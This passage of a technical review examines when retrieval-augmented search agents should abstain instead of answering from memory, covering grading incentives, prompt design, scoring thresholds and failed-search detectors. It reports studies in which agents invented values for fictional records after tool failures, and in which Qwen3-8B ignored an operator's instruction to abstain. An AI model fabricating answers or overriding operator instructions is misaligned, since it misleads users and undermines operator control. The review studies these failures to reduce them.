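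Gu and colleagues' "check first" prompt told the model to verify that it had all the necessary information and to state what was missing if it didn't. This nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' prompts had far weaker effects on whether agents acted on their judgments. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their prompts also gave the models different options. Gu and colleagues' prompt let the model end by reporting what was missing, while Zhang and colleagues' only told the agent when it could answer from memory.

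### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

while abstaining earns 0. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that always signals its uncertainty with one that is otherwise the same but guesses whenever it is unsure. The second scores higher on such a benchmark, so a developer who picks models by score will tend to pick the one that guesses. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three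 different dates, all wrong.

The first half of their argument explains where the plausible wrong answers come from. A model in its first stage of training, on a large body of text, learns which statements are likely. Kalai and colleagues relate its errors to a simpler task, which is to tell true statements from random false ones in an even mix. They prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

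where $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements that the model generates and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the simpler task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both are usually small for facts such as birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it does badly on the simpler task and the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of the school where Hanna Kvitt studied is this kind of fact.

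The second half is the grading argument, which explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, calls it "entirely theoretical" and proposes negative marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The canary test of commercial products used $\lambda = 4$, which gives the threshold of 0.8.

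Search-R1 got no credit for answering "unknown" in training, and it never abstained in the ordinary index-hole test, which fits the argument. But it differs from the other agents in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. Gu and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training their two models further with a reward for correct abstention. The abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7% in one model and from 21.1% to 63.6% in the other. This shows that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not that the lack of such a reward caused the original low rates.

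Other results fit less well with the idea that training simply made agents into good test-takers. With the basic prompt, most of Zhang and colleagues' agents submitted nothing before their actions ran out. A good test-taker would have guessed, because a guess can't score less than no answer. Some agents began to guess when the prompt allowed them to use memory, and others when it also described the deadline and the scoring. A learned habit of guessing also can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined far more often in CustomGPT.ai's product than in the index-hole test.

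Not all training rewards guessing. Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly (Kazei, 2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*).

### Instructions that leave no way to decline

An agent may answer because it has no instructions for what else to do when a tool fails. None of the nine default prompts that Sethi and colleagues audited covers this case. Of the three they tested, CrewAI's led to the most dishonest replies and contained the strongest demand for a final answer. The audit covers only default prompts, and a company can add its own instructions to these.

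Some prompts ask for a guess. *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) describes a method for speeding up multi-hop agents by predicting a search result while the real search is still running. With GPT-5 as the agent, the prompt for each hop told it to answer "only using the search results" and then added: "If uncertain, return a short best-effort answer." The model had to put its reply between sub-answer markers, and the prompt included no marker for a hop that it couldn't answer.

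After the useless search for Hanna Kvitt's education, an agent with this prompt would still be instructed to name a school. Saberi and colleagues' program stops a run early if the search tool repeatedly returns "No relevant information found". But if the tool returns five irrelevant passages, the program gives them to the model and asks for its best effort. Saberi and colleagues didn't test a version without that request, so the prompt is an example of the problem, but we can't tell from their work how many unsupported answers it causes.

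Sethi and colleagues did test the effect of adding instructions. They returned to the prompt that produced 14.10% dishonest replies and tried three changes on the same 688 items:

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to check the tool's result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to check it | 4.51% |
| Require a line with the status "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer | 0.87% |

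With the status line, 92 replies changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. The line also worked with the packages' own prompts. For CrewAI, dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the systems held back for testing.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked a named failure state that it could report instead of answering. Their result is the best experimental support for the third explanation, but the instruction that worked best also listed what counts as failure, including an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text, and made the model decide before writing the answer. Either of these additions could explain some of the improvement.

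Allowing a model to decline isn't enough to make it do so when it can recall an answer. The prompt in the index-hole test allowed "unknown" from the start, but Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used it until the prompt also told it to do so when the results held no evidence. This problem doesn't arise with Sethi and colleagues' fictional records, because a model that reports failure there isn't withholding an answer it knows.

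### How search itself affects abstention

Giving a model a search tool can make it less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions fall into roughly the same three groups as in HopRefusalBench: unknown answers, false premises and missing context ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

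With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. In the HopRefusalBench tests, nine of ten models also did worse with search.

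Xie and colleagues suggest that search has this effect because people write about what they know and seldom about what nobody knows. They used a model to classify the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer. The six models in this analysis abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

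This comparison may exaggerate the documents' influence, because a well-known false premise is easier to recognise with or without a search. In a more direct test, Xie and colleagues added ten such documents per question to the collection, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The search tool may have ranked many of the new documents too low for the models to see.

When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text with no Wikipedia pages, the models mostly responded to the bad results by searching more, much like the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test. The models' average abstention rate stayed at about 50%, but the combined amount of text and searching per correct reply was 3.6 times as high.

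A prompt that presented abstention as a valid response raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. So instructions help here too, but the models still answered about 40% of the unanswerable questions.

Earlier answers may also make an agent less likely to abstain. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question when the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable. They only tested separate questions, but the same effect could occur within a single question, since a search agent that reaches a dead end at hop 3 has usually just answered hops 1 and 2.

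### Recognising a familiar name

Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines, using short factual questions and no search tool. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate directions, some of which a person can interpret. They found directions that track whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

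They then changed the activity along these directions, which made the model either refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it didn't know and would otherwise have refused to discuss. This is causal evidence because only the model's internal activity changed between runs of the same question. Kazei reports that Lindsey and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that recognising an entity suppresses refusal in Claude Haiku 3.5.

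If the architect of the Ostrey library had been famous, a model might recognise the name without having learned where the architect studied. Recognising the name could then suppress "I don't know" at the hop where that would be the right reply. Multi-hop questions seem prone to this, because they often pass through a well-known person or place on the way to an obscure detail. For now this is an extrapolation from single questions to search agents.

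Kazei's own experiments, on models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, suggest that refusal can also depend on superficial cues. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events name a year, so the model seems to have reacted to the date rather than to its own uncertainty.

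Kazei also altered the same model's internal activity just before it replied to questions it had answered wrongly. Pushing this activity towards refusal made most replies open like a refusal, but the model went on to refuse in only about a third of them and returned to answering the question in the rest. Starting the reply with a refusal's opening words worked about as well. Pushing the activity the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the answers that had been right unchanged. Kazei concludes that this part of the model's activity controls how a reply opens and has little to do with what the model knows.

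## When a hop has no support, should the agent answer from memory?

Whether an agent should answer from memory depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the reader needs a source to check. The case for leaving the hop open is strongest for private and fast-changing facts. A strong model often answers questions about public facts correctly from memory, but even Claude Opus 5.5 was right on slightly under half of the index holes it answered. An agent can also answer from memory and label the answer that way, but this helps only if readers take the label into account.

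### Three positions and their defenders

In *Regime Boundary Alignment*, Li and colleagues defend the evidence-only rule. They argue that people expect a system with a search tool to answer from what it finds, so when support is missing, the model "should not silently fill such gaps from memory". Work by do Rosario and colleagues makes the same point about commercial products.

The rule gives the reader a document to check. It also suits facts that memory can't supply, such as the terms of a private contract, and facts that change. Although they didn't test it, do Rosario and colleagues expect a product that always answers to fabricate on private documents. This fits the behavior of the agents that invented values for fictional bank accounts. Finally, the rule helps operators maintain the index, because they never learn that a document is missing if the agent answers correctly without it.

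One argument for falling back on memory is that search results often lack the answer. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten passages from Google Search for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70% of the passages didn't contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the passages conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, so a system that always used the answer based on the passages would get nearly half of them wrong.

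Their method has the model write down what it remembers as an extra passage, or write nothing if it has nothing reliable to add. The model then groups the passages that agree, proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable answer. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, it remembered Zachary Levi, found four retrieved passages supporting Jason Lee, and correctly chose Lee. Across the whole set, the method raised Claude's accuracy from 55.5% with ordinary retrieval to 61.7%.

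*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that trains the model to fall back on memory. During training, the model answers each question with and without passages, and learns to keep its closed-book answer when the passages would mislead it. On multi-hop questions with false passages, Qwen2.5-7B got 13.5% right before this training and 43.9% after it, compared with 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning nearly disappeared when the passages were irrelevant, which is how searches usually fail, with scores of 67.6% and 66.5% on questions from a pharmacists' exam.

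Most of this evidence concerns retrieved text that contradicts memory, which is a different problem from a hop with no support. Both papers also measure only accuracy, where an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the score.

None of these papers argues outright for labelled memory, but some supply parts of the argument. Li and colleagues object to filling gaps *silently*, although their formal rule also forbids labelled answers. *Astute RAG* tags each passage as "own memory" or "external retrieval" while the model works. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such tags are useful because several remembered accounts may repeat one memorised error, and a system that does not record where they came from would count them as independent confirmation. However, the tags in *Astute RAG* are meant for the model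 rather than the reader, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

### How sure the model should be

With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-c$ for a wrong one, answering pays only when the chance of being right, $p$, is above the threshold given earlier:

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one ($c = 1$), the agent should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At $c = 4$, the value in the canary test, the threshold is 80%, and at $c = 9$ it is 90%. A value of $c = 1$ might be reasonable for a trivia game, but questions about drug doses need a far higher one.

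Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt. One model could then be the best choice at every threshold, whereas a model that isn't told the threshold will answer too often for some users and too rarely for others. In the canary test, for example, Google's product, which answers almost everything, ranks second of the three commercial products at $c = 1$ and last at $c = 9$.

In a multi-hop question, $p$ is the chance that the whole chain is right, so a single recalled hop must be more likely to be right than the minimum required for $p$. Suppose a question has three hops, the agent is right 95% of the time on each hop it answers from retrieved text, and the hops are independent. If it recalls one hop, that hop must be at least 55% likely to be right at $c = 1$ and 89% at $c = 4$. If it recalls two, each must be at least 73% likely to be right at $c = 1$ and 92% at $c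 = 4$.

### Scoring Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

The same scoring applies to the index-hole results from Chandradevan and colleagues, with and without the added instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess. The scores below are points per 100 index holes, and a run that ended with no answer counts as 0:

| Agent and questions | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
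| Opus 5.5, Natural Questions | No | 41.6 | 52.9 | −11.3 | −170.0 |
| Opus 5.5, Natural Questions | Yes | 22.2 | 50.6 | −28.4 | −180.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Natural Questions | No | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | −105.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Natural Questions | Yes | 31.1 | 30.0 | +1.1 | −88.9 |
| Opus 5.5, HotpotQA | No | 41.3 | 49.7 | −8.4 | −157.5 |
| Opus 5.5, HotpotQA | Yes | 29.0 | 44.0 | −15.0 | −147.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, HotpotQA | No | 28.3 | 47.7 | −19.4 | −162.5 |
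| Sonnet 5.5, HotpotQA | Yes | 25.7 | 40.3 | −14.6 | −135.5 |

On Natural Questions, Opus 5.5 lost 19.4 right answers to avoid 2.3 wrong ones. A good confidence threshold would instead remove the answers most likely to be wrong. The instruction would help only if $c$ were above about 8.4, at which point the agent should be 89% sure before answering. On HotpotQA, it helps once $c$ is above about 2.2.

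Sonnet 5.5 lost fewer right answers than wrong ones on both collections, so the instruction helped it even at $c = 1$. The 1.1-point gain on Natural Questions is about three questions out of 257 and could be due to chance.

These figures are a reason not to give Opus 5.5 that particular instruction, but they are not a reason to answer every hole from memory, since an agent that abstained on all the holes would score 0, which beats −11.3. The gap is narrower than it looks, partly because string matching marks some right answers as wrong. If about one in nine of the Opus 5.5 answers marked wrong were right, the score at $c = 1$ would rise to 0. Some of the errors also come from misread passages rather than from memory. When the search tool returned only a message explaining that it had found nothing, there were no passages to misread, and Opus 5.5 broke even on the Natural Questions holes,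 with 46.3% right and 46.3% wrong.

Other models fall further short. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when a program forced it to answer after five useless results. GPT-5.4, given no documents, was right on only 34% of the questions it attempted from a set of 1,000 short factual questions used by do Rosario and colleagues. Its score was about −27 points per 100 questions at $c = 1$.

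When the index was intact, the instruction did not lower Opus 5.5's accuracy, which went from 54.1% to 54.9% on Natural Questions and from 58.3% to 61.7% on HotpotQA. How much the choice matters in practice therefore depends on how often users ask about something missing from the index.

### When a right answer is not enough

The scores above give a right answer from memory the same full point as one with a document behind it. A user who has to cite a source would value it less. If a right but unsupported answer is worth $v$ points, answering pays when

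$$vp - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{v+c} \quad (\text{for } v + c > 0).$$

With $c = 1$, lowering $v$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold from 50% to 67%. At $v = 0$, no level of confidence is enough to justify answering from memory. The canary test is stricter still, because even a correct answer from memory loses points.

Much of the disagreement between evidence-only and fallback is about $v$, and an accuracy test can't settle it. An auditor may have no use for a correct figure without a source, while someone choosing a film may not care where the answer came from. The drop in Opus 5.5's score is therefore no reason to abandon the evidence-only rule where sources must be checkable, though it shows how many correct answers an agent can lose by following the rule.

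A model may ignore an operator's instruction not to answer from memory, especially where its memory is strongest. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to abstain when the supporting documents were missing. It still answered between 7.1% and 17.3% of the questions in three multi-hop collections, and 99.6% of those in TriviaQA, which has mostly single-hop trivia questions. They attribute the difference to memorised answers, which seems likely, although TriviaQA differs from the other collections in other ways too.

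### When search displaces an answer the model knew

Searching can also lead an agent to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. Eleven models answered each question from memory, then again as agents allowed up to five searches. On average, 6.7% of the answers that were right from memory became wrong with search. The rate was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 2.7%, and highest for Mistral Large, at 14.1%.

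Astaraki and colleagues suggest three causes, which they didn't test separately. Training may lead models to favor supplied text over memory, conflicting fragments may make a model less confident in facts it has memorized, and an irrelevant result early in the chain may misdirect the later hops. Some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs, since a correct guess in one run won't always be repeated in the next.

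The losses are small compared with the gains. The models averaged 37.2% closed-book and 80.9% with search, so the suppressed answers come to only two or three questions in every hundred. But the documents in this test contained the answers. When the evidence is missing, search can't make up for the answers it suppresses, and *LiveBrowseComp* found far larger drops in that case.

In the same study, Astaraki and colleagues took the questions a model couldn't answer closed-book and compared runs in which the search found something on every hop with runs in which it missed at least one. Accuracy averaged 77.9% with every hop covered and 49.2% with a gap. The lower figure is just under the threshold for $c = 1$ and well below the 80% threshold for $c = 4$.

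Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 14.7 points when a hop was missing, GPT-5 lost 15.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 41.7. Astaraki and colleagues think the models with smaller drops fill the gap from memory. For private documents, they therefore prefer models with larger drops, which they take to be relying on retrieved text. They give the Claude family as an example, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Sonnet 4.5, whose drop was the smallest of all the models. A large drop is also ambiguous, because it could come from a model that guesses badly or from one that abstains.

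### What a partial answer should contain

For the library question, a reply that leaves the second hop open could read:

> Hanna Kvitt designed the Ostrey town library, according to a local history page. I searched for her name with "architect education" and with "biography" but did not find where she studied. From memory, she studied at the Delmouth School of Architecture, but I have not checked this.

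The reader can see which hop the agent established, with its source, and which hop is still open. The list of searches lets the reader judge how thoroughly the agent searched and try other sources, such as the school's own records. It also keeps "I did not find it" from being mistaken for "she had no formal training". The recalled value comes last, under its own label, so an operator who follows the evidence-only rule can leave out that sentence.

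If the unsupported hop comes earlier in the chain, every later hop depends on it, so the reply should state the answer conditionally. An agent that only suspects Emil Sorde was the library's architect could write, "If Sorde designed the library, the answer is the Halvik Institute, where his biography says he studied."

A recalled value shouldn't carry a citation, but models tend to add one. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. In the four larger of their six models, between 89% and 100% of these remembered claims came with a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. Because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, the cited text could not contain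 it. Readers therefore can't tell from an agent's citations which hops it recalled.

Qwen2.5-14B did something close to labelling without being asked. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it reported the value in the passage, gave the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The other five models did this in six cases combined. The passages here contradicted the model's memory, so the result doesn't show that a model would be as open about relying on memory when the passages leave a fact out.

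### Stated confidence and how readers take it

A label could also include the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities. For example, "Likely" means 60% to 70%. Such a scale is useful only if about 65% of the answers marked "Likely" are right.

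There is little reason to assume that a model's stated confidence in a recalled hop matches its accuracy. *Astute RAG* has the model assign a confidence to each candidate answer, such as 95% for Jason Lee and 25% for Zachary Levi. A judging model found 95.0% of these assignments reasonable, but this check did not measure whether answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested also misjudged their own chances of success.

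The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can be a poor guide too. Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B only to answer, then tested it on an even mix of questions with and without support. If it had answered only when these probabilities were high enough to keep errors to 10%, it could have answered just 1.33% of the questions.

Even with a well-calibrated confidence score, an agent must still decide whether to answer or abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that most methods for producing stated confidence need an outside rule to make that decision. An earlier attempt to train models to follow a threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, did not make the models behave differently at different thresholds.

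How readers respond matters just as much, because a wrong answer does less harm if a warning leads them to check it. If a right but unsupported answer earns 0.5 points and an unmarked wrong one loses 4, the agent should be at least 89% sure before it answers. A label that makes readers check the claim, reducing the loss to 0.5 points, would lower that threshold to 50%, but the threshold stays at 89% if readers skip the label. These numbers are illustrative, and the studies discussed here measured models, not how users respond to such labels.

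The nearest evidence comes from Abbas and colleagues' check of their own method. Three people read 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers beside the retrieved passages and judged whether each answer came from the passages or from memory. Their majority judgment differed from the automatic label on 20 answers. In 15 of those, the model had given the passage's value while objecting to it, and the readers took the answer to be from memory. The passages had been deliberately falsified, a situation ordinary users don't face. Still, a reply that mentions both a retrieved value and a remembered one can evidently mislead a careful reader about which value came from which source.

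## Can a failed search be recognised before the agent answers?

Software can sometimes recognise a failed search by checking the query and the returned passages before the agent reads them, but the detectors tested so far either miss most failed searches or reject many good ones. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a detector that looks only at retrieval scores caught 37.0% of the index holes (questions the index could not answer). A language model that read the passages caught 71.0%, but it also rejected the results for 34.3% of the questions the index could answer. Multi-hop questions are especially difficult because the detector has to judge each hop separately.

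### What retrieval scores reveal

The search tool has already scored the passages, so a detector can use those scores with almost no extra computation. The simplest rule is to discard any passage that scores below a set minimum. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used packages for building retrieval systems, filter passages this way.

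One study tested 11 search methods on 28 collections to see how well the top result's score separates successful searches from failed ones. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.75 on collections where matching the topic is usually enough, but only 0.52 to 0.61 on BRIGHT, whose questions need logical reasoning. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to dense retrieval models learning to reward similar meaning, since a passage can be very similar to a query while failing one of its conditions. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) also found the top score to be a weak predictor for every type of model it tested.

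The pattern of the scores is more informative. A passage that answers the query tends to stand out, while a failed search tends to return many passages with similar scores. For example, a search that finds Hanna Kvitt's biography might return scores of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.69, and one that misses it might return 0.85, 0.84 and 0.84. The top score is the same in both cases, but the score gap is not:

$$\text{gap} = s_1 - s_k,$$

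where $s_1$ is the best score and $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th passage. With $k = 25$, the gap raised AUROC on BRIGHT to between 0.61 and 0.65. This is a modest improvement, but it carries over to the answers. When a system answered only the 10% of BRIGHT questions with the largest gaps, 74.1% of its answers were right. Choosing the 10% by top score gave 65.8%, and answering everything gave 63.5%.

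Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, got much better results by training a classifier on 24 features, such as the gaps between scores, how quickly the scores fall and the length of the query. Across eight collections of scanned pages, with 14,514 queries, its AUROC averaged 0.856 when they trained a separate classifier on examples from each collection. On collections not used in training, the AUROC fell to 0.706. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from their own index to get the higher figure. The study also counted a search as successful if it found one page that fully answered the query, so it provides little evidence about multi-hop questions.

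### Detectors that read the passages

A cross-encoder is a model that processes the query and a passage together and gives the pair one relevance score, whereas dense retrieval encodes them separately. Running a cross-encoder on 21 million passages would take too long, so designers apply it only to the few that the search returns. The detector then rejects the results if even the best passage scores below a threshold.

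A cross-encoder may still accept a passage that lacks the needed fact. For example, the search for Kvitt's schooling might return the sentence "After completing her education, the architect Hanna Kvitt opened an office in Ostrey." This closely matches the query and would probably score well, but it doesn't name the school.

A language model can judge whether the passages are enough to answer the query, and in principle it can detect that the school is missing. But the judge that Veselý and colleagues tested did worse than the score-based classifier, with an AUROC of 0.649, and took 6.3 seconds per query instead of 2 milliseconds. It was overconfident on failed searches, where its confidence that the passages were sufficient still averaged 0.77 out of 1.

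The judge was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that read images of the pages with extended reasoning turned off, so a stronger judge might do better. It did better on a second test, which used questions GPT-4o had written about the Czech nuclear regulator's documents. About a third of these questions had no answer in the documents. The judge separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.934 for the score-based classifier. Adding the judge's verdict to the classifier as a feature raised its AUROC to 0.954. At a threshold of 0.5, this combined detector would have let through 6% to 7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 12% for either the judge or the score-based classifier alone.

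### Four triggers tested on index holes

Chandradevan and colleagues connected detectors to the search tool so that it returned a refusal whenever the detector judged that a search had failed. They call such a detector a trigger. They compared four on the index holes:

- **Score-based.** A logistic regression uses 14 statistics of the BM25 scores, such as the top score and the gaps below it. The researchers trained it on 1,461 agent queries, each labelled by whether the results contained a passage with the answer. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate calibration set received a refusal.
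- **Cross-encoder, strict.** The tool refuses when the best passage scores below a threshold, set with the same 5% limit.
- **Cross-encoder, relaxed.** This is the same model with a limit of 10%.
- **Language-model judge.** Qwen3-8B accepts a passage only if it can support an answer or supply the bridge entity that the query asks for. The tool drops the rejected passages and refuses if none are left. The researchers set no limit on its false refusals.

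The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B as the agent, on HotpotQA. The perfect trigger knows which questions are index holes:

| Trigger | Index holes caught | Answerable questions refused | Agent abstained on holes | Right with the full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12.3 | 28.0 |
| Score-based | 37.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Cross-encoder, strict | 39.3 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Cross-encoder, relaxed | 61.0 | 11.3 | 45.0 | 29.7 |
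| Language-model judge | 71.0 | 34.3 | 57.0 | 27.0 |
| Perfect | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 28.0 |

Adding 42 features about the wording of the passages to the score-based trigger didn't help. That version caught 36.0% of the holes and had the same rate of false refusals.

The second and third columns count a question if the tool refused at least one of its searches. An agent that searches more often is therefore more likely to have a search refused, both on holes and on answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched about six times per HotpotQA hole, whereas Qwen3-8B usually searched once or twice. With Haiku as the agent, the same judge caught 93.3% of the holes but refused at least one search on 51.7% of the answerable questions. An operator who changes the agent needs to measure these rates again.

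### From recall to abstention

A trigger's recall is the share of index holes it catches. Chandradevan and colleagues plotted Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on the holes against the trigger's recall. They drew the curve from the ordinary tool, the perfect trigger and several simulated triggers in between, some of which were set to miss a fixed share of failed searches. The four real triggers fell on or near the curve. If new detectors do too, a designer can use a detector's recall to estimate how much it would raise abstention, without running the agent.

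On HotpotQA, abstention rises faster as recall gets closer to 100%. The judge's 71.0% recall raised abstention by 45 points, from 12.3% to 57.0%, and perfect recall added another 40 points. One likely reason is that the agent often rewords its query and tries again after a refusal. When the tool refused every search, Qwen3-8B searched about four times per question. If the trigger catches the first failed search but misses the second, the agent still receives irrelevant passages and may answer from them.

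The curve is useful only for agents that abstain when a tool refuses, and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely abstains. The curve also leaves out false refusals, so two triggers with the same recall appear at the same point even if one rejects five times as many good results.

Chandradevan and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on the performance of triggers that examine one search at a time. In 76% to 92% of searches in hole runs, the deletion changed the results the agent received. In the rest, the agent received the same passages as it would have from the full index, so such a trigger cannot detect the deletion. A simulated trigger that refused only when the results had changed caught 89.3% of the HotpotQA holes and raised Qwen3-8B's abstention to 71.7%.

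### How common unanswerable questions are

Half of the runs in the index-hole test were unanswerable, but an operator's users may ask about missing facts much less often. Let $b$ be the share of questions that are unanswerable, $r$ the trigger's recall and $f$ its rate of false refusals. The share of refusals that are right is

$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

Suppose that one question in five is unanswerable. Out of 1,000 questions, 200 have no answer in the index and 800 do. The HotpotQA rates then give:

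| Trigger | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 74 | 56 | 57% |
| Cross-encoder, strict | 79 | 48 | 62% |
| Cross-encoder, relaxed | 122 | 90 | 57% |
| Language-model judge | 142 | 274 | 34% |

Two-thirds of the judge's refusals are wrong. Compared with the relaxed cross-encoder, the judge catches 20 more unanswerable questions but also refuses 184 more that could be answered from the index. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, even the score-based trigger makes more than 65 wrong refusals and fewer than 20 correct ones.

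A false refusal lowers accuracy only if the agent would have answered correctly and doesn't recover by searching again. The judge made many false refusals with Qwen3-8B but lowered its accuracy by only one point, probably because this agent gets most of the questions wrong. Better agents had more correct answers to lose. With the judge, accuracy on HotpotQA with the full index fell from 54.0% to 45.3% for Haiku 4.5 and from 32.0% to 24.0% for Qwen3-32B.

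### Why multi-hop questions are harder to check

A search can find the right passage for a hop and still not supply the needed fact. Mo and colleagues found this in 27.3% of all hops. Retrieving again didn't help in these cases (accuracy changed by −0.5%). When the passage was missing, reranking the results raised accuracy by 25.3%. A detector that measures relevance will tend to miss failures where the right passage was found, because that passage is relevant.

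The detector also has to check search results against the right question. After the first search in the library example, the agent has a page that names Hanna Kvitt as the architect. If the detector checks whether this page answers the user's whole question, it will reject a search that succeeded. If it checks only the agent's latest query, it will accept Emil Sorde's biography as a good result for "Emil Sorde architect education", although nothing shows that Sorde designed the library. To catch that mistake, it would have to check each hop's results against that hop's sub-question and confirm that the earlier hops have support.

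Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, tried to predict whether the top five passages include every passage that a multi-hop question needs. A search often finds the bridge passage but misses the one with the answer. The predictor combines score statistics from the first search and the follow-up searches with the number of words in the question. On MuSiQue, the evidence was incomplete for 39.5% of all questions and for 20.6% of the half that the predictor rated most likely to have complete evidence.

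Question length was the most useful feature on MuSiQue, probably because longer questions tend to have more hops. But it can't reveal that a document is missing from the index, because deleting a document doesn't change the question. Bacellar tested the predictor on ordinary search failures, and it might do worse when documents are missing.

An operator also has to choose a threshold that meets a target, such as having incomplete evidence for at most 25% of the answered questions. Bacellar chose thresholds on one half of the MuSiQue questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 2,000 random splits. Depending on the target, the thresholds missed it on the second half in 56% to 67% of the splits. A more cautious method missed it in 4% to 7% of the splits but answered fewer questions. With a 20% target, that method found no acceptable threshold in 60% of the splits and answered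 no questions in those splits.

### Predicting the quality of an answer after each search

In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) made two search agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, answer after every search. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the reference answer and trained models to predict that score from the run so far. Most searches didn't change the score.

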